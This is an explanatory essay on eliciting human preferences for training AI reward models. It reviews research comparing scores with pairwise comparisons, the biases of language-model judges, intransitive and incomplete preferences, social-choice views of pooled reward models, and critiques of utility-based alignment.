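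Inferring a reward from the demonstrations doesn't solve the problem either. If the expert always builds a perfect tower quickly, the demonstrations don't show how much quality to give up for speed, or whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, shaky one. A system that cannot build perfect towers needs this information, which the expert could provide by comparing two imperfect towers.

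## Are people more reliable when they score or when they compare?

The expert who compares two imperfect towers could instead score each one. If Christiano's argument against ratings is right, the comparison should be more reliable, because the standard a person uses to score shifts from one judgment to the next. The 2017 test of comparisons against exact scores used a program as the judge, but other researchers have tested people directly.

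### Seven tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to score or compare. In one task, the workers who scored estimated the distances between sixteen pairs of American cities, while those who compared saw two of these pairs at a time and judged which was farther apart.

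The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons. If a worker estimated one distance at 900 miles and the next at 700, the researchers counted the worker as judging the first longer. The error rate is the share of wrong answers, with a tie counted as half an error. Advertising taglines and search results have no right answers, so "error" there means how often the workers disagreed with each other. A later paper by the same group, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), changed several of the figures. In each cell below, the first figure is for comparing and the second for scoring.

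| Task | Error, 2014 version | Error, 2015 version | Median time, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
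| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

Comparing had the lower error on all seven tasks in the 2014 version. Its largest advantage, 29 points on city distances, shrank to 3 points in the 2015 version, where scoring had a slightly lower error on taglines. The tagline task is probably the closest to judging an AI system's answers, because workers had to consider originality, clarity and relevance. The two methods differed by only two points on this task in either version, and the 2015 disagreement rates are not far below the 50% that random answers would produce. The experiments are good evidence that comparing helps people estimate some physical quantities, but weak evidence that it helps them judge writing.

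The comparing version also took less total time in every task, but the two versions may have required different numbers of answers. Ten photographs need ten scores but only five comparisons if each photograph appears once. Each probably did appear only once, since the researchers mention that the comparisons did not link all the photographs together. In that case workers took about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 per score. The comparisons of city distances did link all sixteen items, which takes at least fifteen comparisons, so workers spent at most 5.6 seconds per comparison and 9 per score. Comparing was probably faster per answer, but for some tasks by much less than the difference in total time would imply.

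The circle task shows that people don't always compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. Workers who did that would have made about 17% errors instead of 6%. Someone who sees two circles side by side can tell that one is larger without first estimating that they fill 30% and 35% of their boxes, and so avoids the separate errors in those two estimates. If people did always compare by scoring and subtracting, their scores would be at least as informative as their comparisons. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that no calculation can add information to the data it starts from. A comparison can be calculated from two scores, but the scores can't be recovered from the comparison.

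### How much less noise is enough

A comparison still records only one of two answers, while a score out of 100 can take many values. Shah and colleagues worked out what this costs. Suppose people make n judgments spread evenly over d items. Each score contains a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ₁, and each comparison contains one with standard deviation σ₂ in the difference that the person perceives. In the worst case, the best method of estimation has an average squared error per item of

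σ₁²·d/n for scoring, and

between 0.0008κ·σ₂²·d/n and (5/κ²)·σ₂²·d/n for comparing,

where κ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the differences between items grow relative to the noise. Both errors are proportional to d/n, so twice as many judgments halve either one. A developer therefore cannot expect scores to overtake comparisons, or the reverse, just by collecting more data. The choice depends on σ₁, σ₂ and how far apart the items are.

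The theorem does not establish how low σ₂ must be, because its upper bound on the error for comparing is at least 400,000 times its lower bound. For many items of nearly equal quality, the usual large-sample formula gives an error for comparing of about (π/4)·σ₂²·d/n. If people compare by scoring both items in their heads, σ₂² is twice σ₁², and comparing needs about 57% more judgments than scoring. For comparing to need no more judgments than scoring, a comparison's error variance must be at least 36% lower than that of the difference between two separate scores.

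By a rough estimate from the 2015 error rates, direct comparison reduced the variance by about 62% for circles but only 28% for ages, assuming that the errors are normal and all the pairs in a task are equally far apart. With the same number of judgments, comparing would then work better for circles and scoring would work better for ages, even though scoring ages produced more wrong orderings.

Shah and colleagues also tested complete estimates on the three tasks that allowed it, repeatedly drawing five workers from each group. Comparisons gave a lower squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores gave a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where the two methods had similar noise. Comparisons recovered the order of items better in all three tasks. The result for distances needs some caution because the order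 recovered from scores implies that about 46% of the pairs were the wrong way round. That is hard to reconcile with the revised error of 20% for individual workers, unless a few wild guesses dominated the averages.

They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. This works for circles, but with preferences a developer can usually measure only whether people agree, and they may all be making the same mistake.

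### Ratings and choices for chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran a similar test in *Peering Through Preferences*, using answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each item, then compared the order implied by the ratings with the direct choices. The two disagreed for 59.4% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs both ways, its ratings and choices disagreed for 58%.

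Most of these disagreements involve ties. In 45.0% of the human cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. Even when both methods picked a winner, they picked different ones about a third of the time. The two methods agreed in 40.6% of the human cases, compared with the 33% expected if the ratings had been unrelated to the choices, with the same share of ties and wins in each.

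Different people did the rating and the choosing, so some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. To measure that, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's choice against the majority choice of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. These choices matched 62.7% of the time, and by the same rule, ratings and choices matched 63.1% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the combined judgment of three people should be steadier than one person's. Even so, people who compare seem to disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with people who rate. In another test, raters saw both answers side by side and gave each a number. The order from these scores disagreed with the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, although both methods used the same scale.

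GPT-3.5's inconsistency depends on how the researchers defined a tie, although it cannot come from a change of judge. They showed the model each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed, which happened in 47.1% of cases. In many of these ties, the model was reacting to an answer's position.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each new question, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose the better answer, the picks of the reward model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the one trained on ratings and 33.9% for unselected Alpaca answers. When people gave ratings instead, the order reversed, but the gap was only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with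 553 questions. So the study gives some evidence that judging by choices favours a system trained on choices, but almost no evidence that judging by ratings favours one trained on ratings.

Scores and comparisons match much more closely when the same people make both in one sitting, as they did for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Someone who has just scored one answer 4 and another 2 has a reason to prefer the first, so the correlation is probably higher than it would be for two independent judgments. Annotators agreed with each other only slightly more when comparing than when scoring. Before any cleaning, their agreement was 0.489 for preferences and 0.465 for helpfulness scores.

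The comparisons still contained information that the scores lacked. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry models to preferences derived from the scores, and these models performed worse than those fitted to direct preferences. Recording how strongly people preferred an answer also helped. A Bradley-Terry model that ignored the strength of preference scored 91.5 on RewardBench. Weighting each comparison by 1, 2 or 3, according to whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better, raised this to 92.7 and nearly closed the gap with the model trained on helpfulness scores.

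### Choices and prices

Averaging more judgments reduces random disagreement, but some differences between scoring and choosing are systematic. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of gambles that had similar expected values. In each pair, one gamble offered a high chance of a modest win and the other a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call *preference reversal*.

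A 90% chance of £10 and a 20% chance of £45 are both worth £9 on average. Someone might choose the first gamble over the second but value the first at £8 and the second at £11. Those values imply that this person prefers £10 in cash to the first gamble, and the second gamble to £10 in cash. Together with the choice, these preferences form a circle, so no utility function fits all three.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. People who choose between bets have no price to work out, so they give more weight to the chance of winning. If that is right, asking more people would measure the discrepancy between prices and choices more precisely without removing it. A developer would need more than reliability to decide which question comes closer to what people want.

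Something similar may happen when people judge text. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the denser answer marked it down for being dense. But the raters and the comparers were different people, and one example cannot establish a systematic effect.

### What badly calibrated scores can still tell

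Scores from several people are hard to combine because each person uses the scale differently. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) analysed reviewers' scores for 8,655 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Differences between papers accounted for only about 33% of the variation in single reviewers' scores. The rest came from reviewers having different standards or different opinions of the same paper. Averaging each paper's roughly four reviews raised the figure to 66%.

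A common response is to discard the numbers and keep only the order in which each person ranks things. In 2019 Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah showed that this can waste information even when raters distort the scale in arbitrary ways. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two raters scores which of two drafts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rater would give the better draft a higher score, but may distort the scale in any other way. Each sees only one draft, so there are no rankings to use. Always picking the draft with the higher score may not help either. If a generous rater would give the drafts 0.9 and 0.8, and a strict one would give them 0.3 and 0.2, the generous rater's draft always gets the higher score, but it is the better draft only half the time.

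The trick is to choose at random, but to favour the higher score more when the gap is larger. One such rule picks the higher-scoring draft with probability (1 + gap)/2. If A is the better draft and f₁ and f₂ are the two raters' scoring rules, the chance of picking A is

1/2 + ¼·[ f₁(A) − f₁(B) ] + ¼·[ f₂(A) − f₂(B) ].

Both brackets are positive because each rater would score A above B, so the rule does better than chance whatever the distortions are. In the example, it picks the better draft 55% of the time. This is a modest defence of scores. In the same idealised setting, either rater could have identified the better draft with certainty by comparing the two.

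Coarse rating scales lose more information. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, consider people who agree on the order of n items and make no mistakes, but can only give each item a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Each person approves of everything above a private threshold. A person's ratings therefore separate two items only if the threshold lies between those items, and a platform that doesn't know the thresholds cannot pick out the right people in advance. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking takes a number of people proportional to n². With 100 items, that is on the order of 10,000 people, while an ordinary sorting method needs at most 573 comparisons. The expected number of people for a perfect ranking is infinite, since two items can be arbitrarily close in quality.

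This theorem favors comparisons because it assumes that people can always tell which of two nearly identical items is better. In practice, those are the comparisons people make least reliably. The result is also less of a concern for a developer who only needs to sort answers roughly into good and bad, which takes far fewer ratings.

### Using both

Giving a thumbs up takes little effort and shows roughly how good something is, but comparisons are better at ordering things that are almost equally good. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) fit both kinds of judgment with one set of hidden scores. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item that marks the boundary between good and bad. The model learns this item's position along with everything else, so ratings and comparisons end up on the same scale. They prove that raising someone's rating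 of an item never lowers that item's fitted score relative to the boundary.

In simulations with a fixed amount of effort, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the program could choose which pairs to ask about. Fageot and colleagues do not claim that combining them is always best. They also note that ratings are far more abundant than comparisons in most applications, so a developer who can use only comparisons has to discard most of the available data.

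Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study when to ask people for ratings and when to ask for comparisons. Their program has to find the best few items in a large pool on a small budget. It tends to collect thumbs up or down first and switch to comparisons once it has roughly identified the contenders, because many early comparisons would be wasted on pairs whose order doesn't affect the selection, such as the two worst items. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was also trained on ratings first.

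Goldberger and Rudi first asked whichever question would most reduce the uncertainty about the items' scores. This rule asked for too many ratings, because ratings also reveal how good the whole pool is on average, which doesn't help to pick the best items. Their corrected method counts only information that could help to tell which items belong in the final selection, and it did better in simulations than the few existing alternatives.

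### When the judge is a language model

Language models now supply many of the judgments that developers train on, and they have their own weaknesses in each format. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which a judge model already preferred one, rewrote the other to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the model judge the pair again. Averaged over four judge models, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers but only 9% when it scored them.

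In a second test, both answers followed a set of formatting instructions perfectly and differed only in style. The judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When judges compare answers, they seem to look for a reason to choose one and find it in the style. But identical scores aren't necessarily a sign of good judgment, since a judge that gives most answers the same score would get the same result on equally good answers. Coarse scores may miss small improvements as well as changes in tone.

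In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small GPT models to repeat each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's majority verdict. The verdict never changed in about 30% of the comparisons, but in 28% it went against the majority more than a fifth of the time. On average, eleven repetitions were enough for a majority vote to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. When the same models scored the answers separately, the average gap between the two answers in a pair was under 0.4 on a ten-point scale. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so the verdicts probably varied more than they would for typical pairs.

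Scores from language models have a different fault, because they bunch around a few numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Licht, Sarkar and colleagues had models judge political texts for qualities such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement. Comparisons gave better measurements than the models' stated scores. But a language model assigns a probability to every score it might give, and a developer can use these probabilities to calculate an average score. If a model gives 6 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 10%, its stated score is 6 but its average is 6.5. With this correction, scores did as well as comparisons or better, even though the reference values came from human comparisons, which if anything should have favoured the comparing method. There is no equivalent correction for human scores.

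Huang and Zhou reached a similar conclusion about conference papers. They asked GPT-4o-mini either to score abstracts from 1 to 10 or to compare them in pairs, and turned the comparisons into chess-style ratings. On 232 papers, the two methods ranked about equally well, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with the human reviewers' scores. But almost all the direct scores fell between 6 and 8, so with an acceptance cutoff of 6, scoring identified only 4.3% of the papers that the reviewers had put below the cutoff, while comparing identified 66.4%.

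This advantage disappeared when Huang and Zhou repeated the test on 11,513 papers and adjusted each method's cutoff to reject the right share of papers overall. Scoring then agreed with the reviewers' decisions slightly more than comparing did (0.112 against 0.079, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), with about a quarter as many calls to the model. Both methods did poorly, since rejecting every paper would have been right more often. The models used as judges in these four studies are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current judges may make fewer errors in both formats.

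Where scores fall on the scale matters little for training methods that compare each reward with a group's average, but a developer who wants to keep only the best answer has a problem when many answers get the same score. In Huang and Zhou's smaller test, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest score, so the judge would have had to compare them, or score them more finely, to choose among them.

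## Can one number represent what people prefer?

Even if raters never made careless mistakes, their judgments might not fit on a single scale. Transitivity and completeness are the axioms to check first, because ranking options requires both, even when no lotteries are involved.

### Choosing in circles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to make people choose in circles. He used five gambles, each with one prize:

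| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the bigger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose e, which has the higher chance of winning.

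Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight had at least one circle in their majority choices, and by Tversky's test the circles were statistically significant for five. Afterwards the students were almost certain that their choices had been transitive. Among 36 new students, 13 chose in the predicted pattern with these gambles, but only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large.

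Raters of AI answers could follow a similar rule. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate of two answers if they differ by more than one mistake, and otherwise picks the better written one. The rater then prefers an elegant answer with three mistakes to a plainer one with two, and the plainer one to a dull one with one mistake, but prefers the dull answer to the elegant one. A system trained on many comparisons between similar answers might drift towards elegant, inaccurate answers that the same rater would reject if they saw the first and last answers side by side.

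Tversky counted someone as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that majority choices can be circular even when every choice follows a consistent ranking. They describe a university adviser who, given two places to meet her student, always picks the one nearer to her classroom that day. On Mondays the three possible places, from nearest to farthest, are A, B, C. On Wednesdays they are B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although she ranks the places consistently by distance on any given day.

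Shifting rankings cannot explain every pattern of choices. Any mixture of rankings must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for every three options. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just allowed. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% gets 1.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce, even though this person's majority choices form no circle.

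Six of Tversky's eight students broke the limit, but only one broke it by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the limit significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same student. The test was reasonably sensitive: it detected 76.6% of simulated data sets that lay outside the limit.

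This defence of transitivity doesn't help reward models much. It attributes the circles to rankings that change from one moment to the next, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives each option a fixed score and treats the variation as error. With fixed scores, the higher-scoring option in any pair must win most of the time, so majority choices can never form a circle. A true majority circle therefore contradicts the model, whether the preferences behind it are circular or shifting. Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that Regenwetter and colleagues assume a person draws at random from a mixture of preferences on each choice. If a rater does that, one set of scores is at best an average of several rankings.

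Researchers still dispute how often majority circles occur. Regenwetter and colleagues note that a 1985 reanalysis, with a corrected statistical test, found only one of Tversky's circles significant. According to *Risky decision making*, several recent attempts to replicate his pattern failed. But Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamined the data from Tversky's gambles and the later replications and found many people whose majority choices were circular in the way his theory predicts. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) added response times, which help because people usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. They conclude that a substantial share of the transitivity violations in two data sets reflects circular preferences and can't be explained by any model with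 transitive preferences and noisy choices. So some people probably have circular preferences when they have to trade a small gain on one attribute against a small loss on another. These experiments used gambles, so we can't infer from them how common such circles are when people judge text.

### Options that nobody can rank

Completeness requires a person either to prefer one of two options or to find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

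According to what philosophers call the *small-improvement argument*, being torn between the two options does not make them equal, so they should not be given the same utility. If the offer to move rises by £100, the new offer is clearly better than the old one. If staying and moving had been equally good, moving with the extra £100 would now be better than staying. But someone who was torn before will probably still be torn. The options were therefore not equal, and neither was better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*. A utility function cannot represent it, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

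One objection is that the person may have a ranking without knowing what it is. Perhaps staying is better or worse by the equivalent of £50,000, and £100 is too little to settle the matter. On this view, more thought could reveal the ranking. The argument alone can't rule this out, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies, by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023), as evidence that some people's preferences really are incomplete.

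A set of utility functions can represent a gap. Suppose a traveller cares about comfort and cheapness, and is sure only that comfort deserves between 30% and 60% of the weight. Hotel X scores 8 for comfort and 2 for cheapness, and hotel Y scores 2 and 7. With 30% of the weight on comfort, Y wins by 5.5 to 3.8. With 60%, X wins by 5.6 to 4. If the traveller prefers one hotel to another only when it scores higher at every permitted weight, X and Y are in a gap. They remain in a gap if Y's cheapness rises to 7.2, as in the small-improvement argument. A hotel that scores 8 and 6 beats both at every permitted weight.

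When raters must choose between two options, the data don't show whether they could rank them. Suppose people split evenly between staying and moving, and still split evenly when the offer to move includes £100. Offered the move with or without £100, they take the money 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit all three results. If staying and moving have equal scores, moving with £100 should beat staying 99% of the time. A model fitted to equal numbers of answers for each pair gives staying a score halfway between those of the two offers. It then predicts that people will prefer moving with £100 to staying 68% of the time, although they have no such preference.

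Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say that they have no preference. That helps, but people could give this answer either because they value the options equally or because they can't rank them. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to ask again after slightly improving one of the options.

### One score for many people

The adviser's three weekday rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, are the same ones that produced a majority cycle among three equal groups of people with consistent preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting puzzle in 1785. Each option wins half of its comparisons, so a reward model fitted to such votes gives all three the same score and does not represent the cycle.

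Even without a circle, a pooled reward model does something more specific than measure what "people" prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that it behaves like a voting rule. Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both answers in each comparison independently from the same pool, and lets the model give every answer any score. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

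average over z of logistic( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y over z),

where z is an answer drawn from the pool. The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side is its actual win rate. The left side rises with r(y), so answers with higher average win rates get higher scores. Voting theorists call this ranking the *Borda count*. The result holds whether or not people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

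Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. These are the win rates:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. This ranking is defensible, since 40% of raters put A last and none put B last. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours such compromises, and that its critics think it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

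But the result also depends on technical decisions that few people would see as choices about whose preferences count. If the developer leaves out C, which every rater considers worse than B, then A comes first with 60% of the votes. A also comes first if the developer keeps C but replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training, because the model then ranks answers by how many pairs they win, and A wins both of its pairs. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems are trained this way.

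The classic argument for giving a whole group one utility function is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the system's preferences do too, and that everyone holds the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

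U(x) = w₁·U₁(x) + w₂·U₂(x) + … + wₙ·Uₙ(x).

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. He argued separately that the weights should be equal, but equal weights mean little until someone decides how one person's scale compares with another's. Pooled comparisons don't provide the individual utilities either, since they record only how many people prefer each answer.

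A fitted reward model can even fail Harsanyi's condition about unanimous preferences, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They study reward models that score an answer with a weighted sum of its features, much as the last layer of a neural network does. In a simple version of their example, answers have two features. A majority of 60% likes both, the second much more than the first, while the other 40% dislikes the first and doesn't care about the second. Answer A has slightly less of the first feature than answer B and slightly more of the second. Everybody prefers A, the majority because it has more of the second feature and the minority because it has less of the first. But the first feature alone predicts nearly all the other votes as well as any set of scores could, so the fitted model gives it a positive weight and the second feature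 almost none. The model therefore gives A a lower score than B.

Ge and colleagues prove that a reward model that scores answers by their features can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less, with any of the usual ways of measuring the model's errors. This can't happen if the model is free to give each answer its own score, because an answer that everybody prefers to another has the higher average win rate. A large network is somewhere between these two cases. They also construct a different rule that always respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking whenever one exists and the features can express it.

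The frequency of circles in pooled annotations for language models is hard to measure. A circle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, so a dataset such as HelpSteer2, with two answers per prompt, can't contain any. Circles can also arise by chance when each pair is judged only once. If three answers have a true order and each comparison is right 70% of the time, 21% of triples will look circular, compared with 25% if raters flip coins. A count of circular triples is therefore little evidence of real circles unless many people judge each pair. Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 sets of choices pooled across people, mainly from earlier research on transitivity, and only four broke their limit significantly. This suggests that the individuals had consistent rankings, but such individuals can still produce a circle when their choices are pooled, as Condorcet's voters show. In *Context-Dependent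 Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) expect this problem particularly in subjective, open-ended tasks.

### When the order of events matters

Bowling and colleagues found that a utility for a whole course of behaviour can be expressed as a sum of rewards for each step only if preferences satisfy a further axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The axiom implies that placing the same event before two histories can weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it.

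Some ordinary tasks break this axiom. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors in turn and may keep to either side, as long as it keeps to the same side in both. The better side in the second corridor depends on which side the robot took in the first, so an earlier event can reverse the preference over what follows.

In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that no reward on states and actions can express certain tasks of this kind. To prove this for the corridor example, let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. The two good policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two bad ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂. If both good policies earned more than both bad ones, the good pair would have the larger total, which is impossible.

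The task becomes easy if the state includes a memory of the first corridor, because the developer can then reward the robot for making the same choice again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that such rewards work only if each state contains all the relevant history. Without careful design, the rewards cannot easily represent the wish to keep a promise or the value of a life that makes sense as a story. A chatbot's reward model usually reads the conversation so far, including any promise made three messages earlier. But if an agent works for weeks from a shortened record, that record may omit the promise.

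Assigning utilities to whole histories can avoid the problem, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this worsens the ambiguity Mindermann and Armstrong found in inferring preferences from behaviour.

### Values that may not share a scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these problems have a common source in what they call the *preferentist* approach to AI alignment. It consists of four claims, all of which they reject:

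- People's behaviour is approximately the maximisation of a utility or reward function.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health, rather than having preferences that already exist and only need to be measured. Saying that someone prefers A to B leaves out the reason, which makes it hard to predict what they would want in a new situation, as with Alice's choice of vegetables over ice cream in the earlier example.

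Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then tries to combine these evaluations, and finally acts. The second stage may fail, for example when someone judges one country better for freedom and another better for security but has no rate for trading freedom against security. Using a utility function means assuming that this stage always succeeds, and the function doesn't record the reasons for a trade-off.

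Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the objection has limits. They say people are usually willing to put their values on one scale in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework, so a reward function may be reasonable for the holiday agent. They also admit that a complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance in new situations. Reward functions are useful because they are compact, and any alternative would have to be compact too.

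They propose aligning a system with standards that suit its social role. They argue that RLHF already works this way, however its developers describe it. Raters are usually asked how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, not which answer would make their own lives better, so their choices are evidence about a standard. For a general assistant, that standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain of what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others.

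The distinction affects whose judgments should count. If most raters don't notice that an image is demeaning to a group they don't belong to, averaging their judgments of harm will give the wrong answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the judgments of those most affected, or in some cases giving them a veto. Similarly, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have a right to block it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each system to agree on its standards, and expect those standards to differ between systems.

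This mostly changes what the number stands for rather than removing it. Two of the methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name as first steps, RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness and constitutional AI (training a model to follow a written list of principles), still reduce judgments to a training signal. People also disagree about standards, and three groups' combined rankings of three possible rules for an assistant can form a circle, just as their rankings of three answers can. The negotiation therefore needs a procedure for settling such cases. The advantage is that raters may agree more readily on whether an answer meets a stated standard than on which answer they like, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer no experiment to test this.

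### Someone still has to choose

Those who favour utility functions can reply that an agent booking a hotel must trade comfort against price, whether or not anyone has decided how much each is worth. A mathematical result supports this. Suppose a designer judges policies by two values and can also mix policies at random. Then any policy that no other policy beats on both values has the highest weighted sum for some pair of weights. An agent that avoids policies beaten on both values therefore behaves as if it had weights, and writing them down lets people inspect them and object.

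But this argument doesn't require the traveller to use the same weights every time. The traveller could book X on one trip and Y on the next without being inconsistent, because neither hotel is better under all the permitted weights. A single utility function would fix one set of weights permanently. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether fixing the weights clarifies a person's values or misrepresents them.

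A stronger argument for completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can lose out through a series of trades. Suppose someone cannot rank a week in Cardiff against a week in Bangkok, even if the Cardiff trip includes a free breakfast. If they start with the Cardiff trip with breakfast, they may swap it for Bangkok, then swap Bangkok for Cardiff without breakfast, because they don't prefer what they give up in either trade. They end up with a plainly worse trip than the one they started with. This is called a *money pump* argument, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Johan Gustafsson for its most extensive version.

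They also cite a reply by Elliott Thornley, which Petersen later formalised. The traveller can follow a rule of never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. They may still swap Cardiff with breakfast for Bangkok, but they must then refuse Cardiff without breakfast. The rule prevents the loss without requiring the traveller to rank Bangkok against Cardiff. However, the traveller has to remember past offers, and the choice between Bangkok and plain Cardiff depends on those offers. Someone who had never held the breakfast offer could choose either.

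The claim that a rational agent must have a single utility function therefore doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, but they still have to choose. If the user is available, an assistant can present both hotels and let them decide, which is what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want from it. They worry that a system with complete preferences would steer people towards one career or form of society before those people had made up their minds. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions alone can't ask about each of them, so a rule, a default or chance has to settle the rest. Training has the same problem. If a change to the policy leads to more comfortable but more expensive hotels, the algorithm needs a relative weight for comfort and price to determine whether to make the change. It could accept only changes that improve both, but it would then stop at the first policy where any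 further improvement in one makes the other worse.

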